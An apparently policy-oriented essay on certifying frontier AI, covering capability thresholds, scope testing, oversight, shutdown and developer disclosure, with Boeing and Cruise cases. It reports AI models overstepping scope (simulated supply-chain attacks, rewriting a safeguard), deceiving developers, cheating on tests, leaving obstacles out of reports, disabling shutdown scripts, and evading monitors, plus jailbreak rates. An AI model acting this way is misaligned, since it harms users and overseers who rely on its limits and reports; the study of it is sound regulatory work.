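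The release was consistent with the framework because reaching the threshold obliges OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards but does not bar release. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and decided that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The important judgement was therefore whether the safeguards were good enough, which is harder to measure than hacking ability.

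In one OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests when attackers tried to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 83% chance in 20. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the model's own refusals. But a criterion for safeguards should count attackers who eventually succeed. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this by passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.

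The threshold leaves the assessor to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well defended. Outside testers have found different limits to what models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on its easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither of the two models it compared solved an "Elite" one. UK AISI built a network called Zero Energy that was tougher than its earlier ones and had no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

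The Zero Energy result is strong evidence about ability but weaker evidence about harm, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A test capped at $200 per run would have missed at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes, so a certifier should publish the budget with the result.

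A capability threshold can also be too strict. Keeping a model off the market protects nobody if its dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, as Anthropic argued about Fable and GPT-5.5. A certifier could compare each new model with what the public can already use, but a series of small increases could then pass without any single model looking dangerous. Setting a fixed ceiling and using the comparison only below it would be safer.

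### Purpose as a substitute for goals

To test a system against its goals, a certifier needs a written statement of what it should pursue and avoid, specific enough for two assessors to agree on whether the system followed it. For a narrow system, the intended purpose provides most of that statement. Paige Prostate is supposed to find cancer on slides, and a pathologist can check whether it did. A driverless shuttle's operating conditions are just as useful, because they specify the roads and weather in which it has to behave correctly.

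A program's stated purpose can differ from what it has learned to do. A company may say its recruitment software finds the best applicants when the software favours people who resemble earlier recruits. The AI Act requires developers to state in the technical file what the system optimises for, so an assessor could notice the difference there before testing anything.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates models built for a specific task from those built without one. When a model has no specific task, a certifier has nothing to compare its results with. For example, a general model's harsh reply to a customer could be a failure or exactly what the user asked for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, describe the attempt to cover general models in the Act as "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

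### Behaviour specifications as a standard

Some developers publish a document that could fill this gap. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a similar document called a constitution. OpenAI trains its models on examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply. It also turns some of the principles into narrower rules, such as a ban on romantic role play with users it believes are under 18. A certifier could test that rule by sending the model a thousand conversations in which the user appears to be under 18 and counting the violations.

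Other principles are much harder to score. OpenAI wants its models to show common sense when they act as agents, and two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether a model did. Principles can also conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave twelve leading models scenarios that required a choice between two legitimate principles. The models' behaviour diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and the researchers concluded that strong divergence often points to a gap or contradiction in the specification. A certifier who tested those cases would have no clear standard for judging the responses.

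The larger problem is that the developer writes the specification and could delete a rule that its model keeps breaking. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum contents for the specification, as the FRONTIER Act would for safety frameworks, and by tying each certificate to one version of it. The developer could still choose its model's tone and opinions, but it would have to state, for example, whether the model may ever spend a user's money without asking.

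### Staying within scope

A certifier can also test whether an agent stays within what its user authorised, which is narrower than testing its goals. AISI gives each of its hacking tasks a defined scope and a set of rules, and its staff read transcripts to catch models that cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one comparison cheated, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

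An agent's scope is only as clear as its instructions. In the British incident of July 2026, according to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI intended everything else to be off limits too, but it had given the agents live internet access.

AISI then built a simulation of this kind of situation. The model has a difficult hacking task, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be open by accident. Other language models simulate the websites and people, so nothing real is at risk. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that many scenarios begin with a summary of supposed earlier work, like those that agents write when they run out of memory. This lets AISI test the late stage of a long task without running all of it. AISI ran each of 90 scenarios five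 times, with a limit of 200 turns.

AISI counted a run as a failure if the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people download. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

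OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures presumably come from different scenarios or settings. The card also reports that when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs, which cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. But users often write vague instructions, so a certifier should test with the wording that customers are likely to use.

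OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a decoy outside its task during very hard hacking problems (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looks for a way around a barrier in office work (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Seriously oversteps in simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completes a supply-chain attack in simulation (UK AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

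A law that said only that a model must stay within scope would let the developer choose favourable tests. Part of the disagreement may come from what AISI counted, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a 2026 study of the July incident, found that some models stopped after reasoning that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while others stopped after meeting practical obstacles. A model that stops only because the attack is too difficult will probably go further once it becomes more capable. Testers should therefore record the first step outside the scope as well as the completed attack.

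A criterion that rewarded asking for permission would rate Astra the safest of the three models, although it attacked most often. Astra asked in 81% of cases, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But Astra sometimes went ahead after an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, even when it had recognised the reply as automated.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and if it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about real use. This is less of a problem for the coding test because OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 serious flags, about one for every 1,600 tasks. In one case, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only the main version of some code to go live, so that it made an exception.

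OpenAI has since cited scope as a reason for shelving a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026, ahead of a planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks, and that Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

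This is the best evidence so far that a developer will hold back a product over such a criterion, but it does little to establish a standard, because Jain gave no figure for the threshold in these reports. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had shelved 6.1 partly over concerns about honest reporting, so outsiders cannot tell how far 6.2 had to improve before OpenAI accepted it.

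### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Regimes differ on how much control people should have. Article 14 of the AI Act requires an override, while passengers in a driverless car can only request a stop.

Only an experiment can show whether a person who can override an AI system will notice its errors and act on them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

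The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because a real product that was wrong so often would lose doctors' trust. But rare errors may be harder to catch, since a doctor who has seen 500 correct suggestions has little reason to doubt the next one.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A rule that always requires a human to approve the output could therefore make an accurate system less accurate, though it might still be worth having for accountability.

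Certifiers could measure oversight by planting errors. Suppose a certifier hides 20 good applicants among 400 rejections that a recruiter reviews. If the recruiter catches eight, the catch rate is 40%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%. The certifier should give the recruiter the same workload as in the real job and count the correct decisions that the recruiter overturns.

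When an agent acts on its own, a person can often intervene only if the agent asks first. OpenAI tested this in simulated office work, with tasks designed to tempt models into mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but the rate fell to 7.4% when it had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The policy helped Astra less, cutting its rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests measure whether the agent asks, so a certifier would still need to find out whether busy users read the question before clicking "yes".

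### Whether a system accepts being stopped

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their task. The researchers, from Palisade Research, a group that investigates dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested another problem. The model could edit the shutdown program but had been told to let the shutdown happen. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the program so that they could finish the problems. In some versions of the experiment, a model did this in up to 97% of runs.

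Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, objected in 2025 that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the pair told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance they had reproduced disappeared. This is good evidence against the idea that the models wanted to survive. It is less reassuring for a certifier, because the people who write instructions for real agents will not always say which instruction takes priority.

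OpenAI tested its newer models on a smaller interruption, in which a second model blocks an action and tells the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command. Astra never did, but without the number of runs, readers can't tell how high its true rate could be.

The Palisade experiment also suggests that the off switch should be somewhere the system cannot reach. A certifier can check this without predicting the model's behaviour, for example by requiring a separate computer to cut the power. This works only while the system stays in one place. After one of Anthropic's models published malicious code that ran on 15 outside computers, switching off the model would not have removed the code.

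Stopping a system also depends on someone noticing the problem. In the July incident, AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came about three days after the behaviour began. A useful measure would therefore be the time from the first unauthorised action to the stop. Monitoring is also getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models, and that the model sometimes shortened its reasoning when told that a monitor was present. The clearest evasion came when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade, so the results show that it can evade monitoring, not that it does so habitually. A certifier could run the same exercise and require the monitor to catch a minimum share of the attempts.

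### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

| Regime | Physical harm | Goal specification | Human control | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's agency | Risk of physical harm | Goal alignment | Mechanisms for control | The agency's board |
| FDA, AI devices | Clinical errors, such as missed cancers | Intended use | Often a doctor's final decision | The FDA |
| EU, high-risk systems | Risks the provider identifies, and accuracy | Intended purpose | Override and stop | Usually the provider |
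| EU, driverless vehicles | Indicative rate of deaths, and collision tests | Operating conditions and traffic scenarios | A passenger can request a stop | The maker proposes, the authority decides |
| China, chatbots | Minor part of the content test | Mostly political and social content rules | No test | The standard, then the CAC |
| US order of June 2026 | Hacking ability | None published | None published | No pass mark published |
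| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Weapons and infrastructure | Scheming and unintended goals | Evading shutdown | No pass mark |
| FRONTIER Act | Mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Developer's own framework | Escape from the developer's control | A verifier, under federal rules |
| OpenAI's own framework | Capability thresholds | Model Spec and scope tests | Monitoring that can stop activity | OpenAI |

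Scherer wanted elected legislators to decide how much risk the public should accept. In most of these regimes, an agency or the company that wants to sell the product decides instead. OpenAI decided alone that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient and that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Its caution over 6.1 is to its credit, but it could have chosen a lower standard, and a rival may do so.

Legislators could limit the risk of the worst outcomes, such as the yearly chance that a model enables a mass-casualty attack, and leave an agency to convert that limit into tests, because they probably cannot write a separate limit for every ability of every model. The conversion would be rough, since nobody has good data on such attacks, but at least the public would know what level of safety the agency was trying to achieve.

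Benefit should count when the people who bear the risk also receive the gain. A man whose slide goes through Paige Prostate may get a false alarm, but he may also have a cancer found earlier, so it makes sense for the FDA to weigh the two. The same reasoning supports comparing driverless cars with human drivers, because rejecting a safer car would leave people on more dangerous roads. It is much weaker for catastrophic misuse, because the customers who save time with a model may live far from the victims of an attack. The FRONTIER Act would still let a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hacking tools are an intermediate case because they also help defenders. Limited release, as with Astra, provides some of that benefit without assuming that it outweighs the risk.

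*Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines how guidelines and technical standards could make the AI Act more genuinely risk-based. Kaminski's more basic objection, in *The Developing Law of AI*, is that regulators who focus on risk tend to improve a technology without asking whether anyone should use it at all. A city that buys face recognition to identify protesters may do more harm with an accurate system than with a bad one. Better accuracy tests would not solve that problem, so legislators have to decide separately which uses to forbid, as the EU did with the AI Act's short list of banned practices.

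## What developers can be made to disclose

A system's developer holds most of the evidence about its dangers, purpose and controls, and a certifier can apply its criteria only to what the developer shows it. Scherer's list of disclosures begins with the complete source code. For a learned system, the code is seldom the most useful item, and a regulator that can ask for only a few things should probably ask for something else first.

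### What each item shows

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that advises customers on painkillers. Testers notice that it recommends the chain's own brand suspiciously often, but they cannot tell why from its answers alone.

The source code would show how the program passes a question to the model, what it logs and, if the chain includes the training code, which answers the training rewarded. A rule that moves the chain's products up a list would show that the program favors them, but there may be no such rule. The same few hundred lines of code can run many different sets of weights. The training code has the same limitation, since developers could use one training program to teach a model to write poetry or insecure code by changing only the data.

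In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated. Google was probably right about source code on its own, but an examiner can ask for much more than code.

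With the weights, the examiner can run the model without the chain's instructions and see whether the preference remains. The examiner can also retrain the model slightly to see what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. The weights also have a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. A regulator could compare the fingerprint of the model it tested with that of the model on the company's servers. Harmless compression would also change the fingerprint, so a mismatch would justify questions but not prove cheating.

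The training data might show that the chatbot learned its preference from the chain's advertisements. Examiners can also check the data for illegal or copyrighted material and for test questions the model has already seen, but they can read only a sample. China's standard requires a sample of at least 4,000 items. If one item in 10,000 is illegal, a sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing none.

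Before each conversation, a company gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which may include recommending the company's own brand. The system prompt is often a page or two of plain language, which makes it the easiest item to check. The examiner also needs the filters, databases and tools around the model. A company can change all of these in minutes without retraining, so the regulator should ask for dated versions.

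Test environments and results show what the developer has checked. Suppose the chain reports that the chatbot gave safe dosage advice in 99% of 1,000 tests, but the test description shows that every imaginary customer was an adult taking no other medicine. The regulator then knows that the tests did not cover children or drug interactions, which it could not learn from the code or the weights. A description may also be wrong, as when Anthropic's models had internet access that their testers believed was off. The regulator should therefore be able to rerun some of the tests in a working copy of the environment.

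Incident records show how often customers ask about overdoses, which bad answers reached them, and how long the company took to respond, none of which a laboratory test can measure. A new product has no such history, but its developer may have records from trial users or an earlier version.

### The limits of asking questions

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out, because no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. A developer that knows the questions can also correct the system's answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

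Access to a model's weights allows stronger attacks. An examiner can use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, to search for prompts that make the model fail. These prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Testers without the weights can partly make up for this by developing attacks on models with public weights and then using them on the closed model. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

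Internal access may also supply evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Testers who only ask the model questions can only collect examples of its answers. If a classifier that reads the model's internal activity could not tell whether the user claims to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to explain a large model thoroughly, so attacks and retraining are the more dependable benefits of white-box access for now. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access.

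*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit requires. This access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's design, and carries less risk than handing over its internals. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but later research on evaluation awareness has weakened that claim. Fresh slides and a record of the answers provide most of what an auditor needs for a narrow product such as Paige Prostate, but not for a model that might hack a hospital.

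Access has improved since 2024, but unevenly. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders still depend on developers' discretion and often get only black-box access, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. CAISI and UK AISI have had deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators get days rather than weeks for testing, and limited information that they often cannot verify. It proposes three levels of access, from black-box tests with minimal information to white-box tests with comprehensive information. A law should specify how long access lasts as well as its level. Developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for retraining a model, so a tester who receives the weights for three days without those settings will accomplish little.

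### What Boeing told the aviation regulator

A developer can disclose a great deal and still mislead its regulator. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines tended to push the plane's nose up in a tight, high-speed turn, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down automatically. Boeing also wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let pilots of the older 737 switch to the MAX after a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, because simulator sessions would have cost airlines far more.

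The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes minutes of a 2013 meeting on how to describe MCAS. Boeing employees worried that presenting it as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to call it MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

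In 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could act only in high-speed turns, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. According to a Justice Department statement of facts, Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which includes takeoff and landing speeds. Boeing told the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness but not the training group. The redesign, which Boeing approved in March 2016, also let MCAS move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6.

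About three hours after that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The committee could not establish whether he knew of the redesign. In November he noticed MCAS activating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The Justice Department found that neither man told the FAA about this. The FAA's final training report did not mention MCAS.

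Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided information but objected to how it did so. An international review concluded that the information was fragmented and had gone to disconnected groups, so FAA staff could not easily see what the system meant for the aircraft.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing never gave the FAA the test result, and no rule required it to.

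MCAS was conventional software. An engineer could have learned from its code that it activated at low speeds and relied on one sensor at a time, but not how long a startled pilot would need to react. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers of airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about any failure they expect or have found to be hazardous or catastrophic. They must also report later changes. These duties would almost certainly have covered both the expansion of MCAS and the ten-second test. The FAA still has to make sure the information reaches every group that needs it.

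Punishment for the concealment was less certain. Boeing admitted in 2021 to conspiring to defraud the FAA, but a jury acquitted its former chief technical pilot of fraud the next year. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the company in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit declined to rehear a challenge to the dismissal by crash victims' families (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

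### What Cruise left out

After the October 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise had to report to the vehicle safety agency NHTSA within a day and again after ten days. The rule expressly required details of what happened after the impact. Neither report disclosed that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise filed an updated report the following month and maintained that its review had been reasonable and in good faith.

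NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched video it had requested from Cruise. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for complying with the reporting rule, and meet with the agency every quarter. It also had to report its mileage, traffic violations and any software updates likely to affect its driving. The fine was small for a company that General Motors controlled. California's suspension of Cruise's permit did more damage because it kept the company's driverless cars off San Francisco's roads.

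The order against Cruise applied only to Cruise. In 2025 NHTSA amended the general reporting rule and gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The extra time may make reports more complete, but the agency waits longer for them, and the company still writes the summary. The original recording exposed Cruise. The equivalent for an AI agent is the log of its actions, so companies should have to preserve the logs of serious incidents and send them with their reports.

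### Regulators and the public

A regulator can keep a developer's secrets confidential, but publication can't be undone. Publishing test questions spoils them for later tests, and publishing a model's weights amounts to releasing the model. Public disclosure is still important because it lets outsiders check the regulator as well as the company. A study could link missing clinical trials to recalls of medical AI only because the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions.

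A sensible rule would give the regulator the full material and the public the conclusions, the methods and the number of tests. American law mostly allows this division because it limits mandatory publication more strictly than inspection.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. Weights, training methods and unpublished test results can qualify. Trade secret protection does not entitle a company to sell a regulated product while refusing to show the regulator how the product works.

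The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to register its pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. Whether it did depended on the law in force when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could claim compensation for data submitted in those years. It could not do so for data submitted later, because the statute then allowed the agency to disclose safety data, and Monsanto had accepted that condition in return for the right to sell. Congress could therefore require AI developers to disclose safety evidence, and even publish some of it, if the law said so before they submitted it.

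The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets they learn in their work, unless another law authorises it. The Act does not cover a private verifier, whose duties come mainly from its contract and from ordinary trade-secret law. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential business information when someone requests its records. The Supreme Court made withholding easier in 2019, when it ruled that the business need not show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. The exemption would probably cover unpublished safety tests, so it could prevent researchers from checking an agency's work.

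Oregon requires drug companies to report costs, revenues and prices, and it posts most of this online. It normally withholds trade secrets but may publish them in the public interest. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that this exception allowed the state to take its members' property without compensation. PhRMA won in the lower court but lost on appeal to the Ninth Circuit in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). One appeal judge, Carlos Bea, reasoned that Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy.

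PhRMA had challenged the law as a whole, and Oregon had not yet published any trade secrets, according to the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation. PhRMA (2026), which lost the case, argues in its February 2026 petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling means drug makers can never claim compensation. A company whose secret a state had published would have a stronger case than PhRMA did.

California's law on training data raised the same issue for AI. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a high-level summary of their datasets covering twelve topics. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its data or methods to be unusually sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training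 data transparency law*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, as LawAI notes, which makes it harder to argue that a summary destroys a developer's advantage. A law requiring the datasets themselves would be much easier to challenge.

### Source code and trade agreements

Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), a member may not require access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using software that belongs to a company from another member country. Regulators and courts may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

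The clause does not protect American companies from American regulators. It might protect a Canadian developer from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, under which the Energy Department could demand code before release. The department would reply that it was conducting a specific examination, or that national security justified the demand. A standing requirement for every powerful model probably does not count as specific. Scherer's proposal is easier to defend, because it did not make a certificate a condition of sale. The clause also does not mention weights, which are numbers produced by a training program, and lawyers could argue either way about whether they are source code.

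Regulators can partly avoid the problem by asking for test results, system prompts and descriptions of test environments. For a learned system, they lose little by asking for these before the code.

### Free speech

American companies also argue that a compulsory report is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts accept disclosure duties more readily when they concern facts about a product. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, which broadly requires a law to serve a substantial public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Judge Bea disagreed about the duty to disclose pricing strategy, which he did not consider commercial speech. He would have applied strict scrutiny to that duty, a test that few laws pass. The Supreme Court could still adopt his view if it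 takes the case.

The judge in the xAI case accepted that consumers could use training-data summaries to decide whether to trust a model. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out that he denied xAI emergency relief but did not rule that the law is constitutional. In April 2026 xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI law, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

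Confidential reporting does not remove the problem entirely. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, although the assessments would have gone only to the state. The court objected that companies had to give opinions on which content was harmful. An AI law is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge if it requires existing records, such as failure rates and logs, than if it makes developers write an opinion on which political answers are dangerous.

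### Examining weights without taking a copy

Each copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing its weights to hackers. If it gives copies to three agencies, each with a 3% yearly chance of theft, the chance that someone steals at least one copy in a given year rises to about 11%. Government agencies do get hacked. In 2015 the United States disclosed that intruders had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Someone who stole the weights of a model that can hack could run it without the filters that restrict ordinary users.

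Casper and colleagues describe ways to examine a model while it stays on the developer's computers. Inspectors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. They can also work remotely through an interface that lets them run experiments on the weights but not copy them, and they could develop those experiments on a mock model first. Remote access needs careful design because some outputs reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling developers' objections to particular requests. They also point to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules.

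*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) argues that on-site work would be better but is unfeasible at present. Whether or not the testers work on-site, the developer controls the computers, so it could watch their questions or substitute a better-behaved model. Fingerprints of the weights would help guard against substitution, and the testers could save their most important questions for the final day.

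The agency should take its own copy of the weights only if it can explain why access at the developer's site is not enough. It would not need to exhaust black-box tests first, as an EU notified body must, since its inspectors could study the weights on site from the start.

### Disclosure by regime

| Regime | What an agency or assessor gets | Source code and weights | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
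| Scherer's agency | All technical information, including test environments and results | Complete code; weights not mentioned | Left open |
| FDA, medical devices | The maker's studies, risk analysis and version history | Not routinely | Summary of the decision |
| EU, high-risk systems | Technical file, through a notified body or on request | Only when other means fail | Database entry for most Annex III systems |
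| EU, general-purpose models | Documentation, and access for evaluation | On request from the Commission | Summary of training content |
| EU, driverless vehicles | Safety documents; test results on the maker's premises | Not expressly required | Not the maker's test results |
| US, driverless vehicles | Crash reports, and more on request | Not routinely | Crash data from NHTSA |
| China, chatbots | Self-assessment, test questions and a test account | Not on the published lists | Name and filing number |
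| CAISI agreements | Model access, often with weaker safeguards | Terms not public | Little since June 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Whatever the Energy Department needs | Both, on request | No report required |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Records, staff and systems that the verifier reasonably needs | Where reasonably needed | Redacted report |
| SB 813 | Whatever the verifier's contract allows | By contract | No report on the model required |
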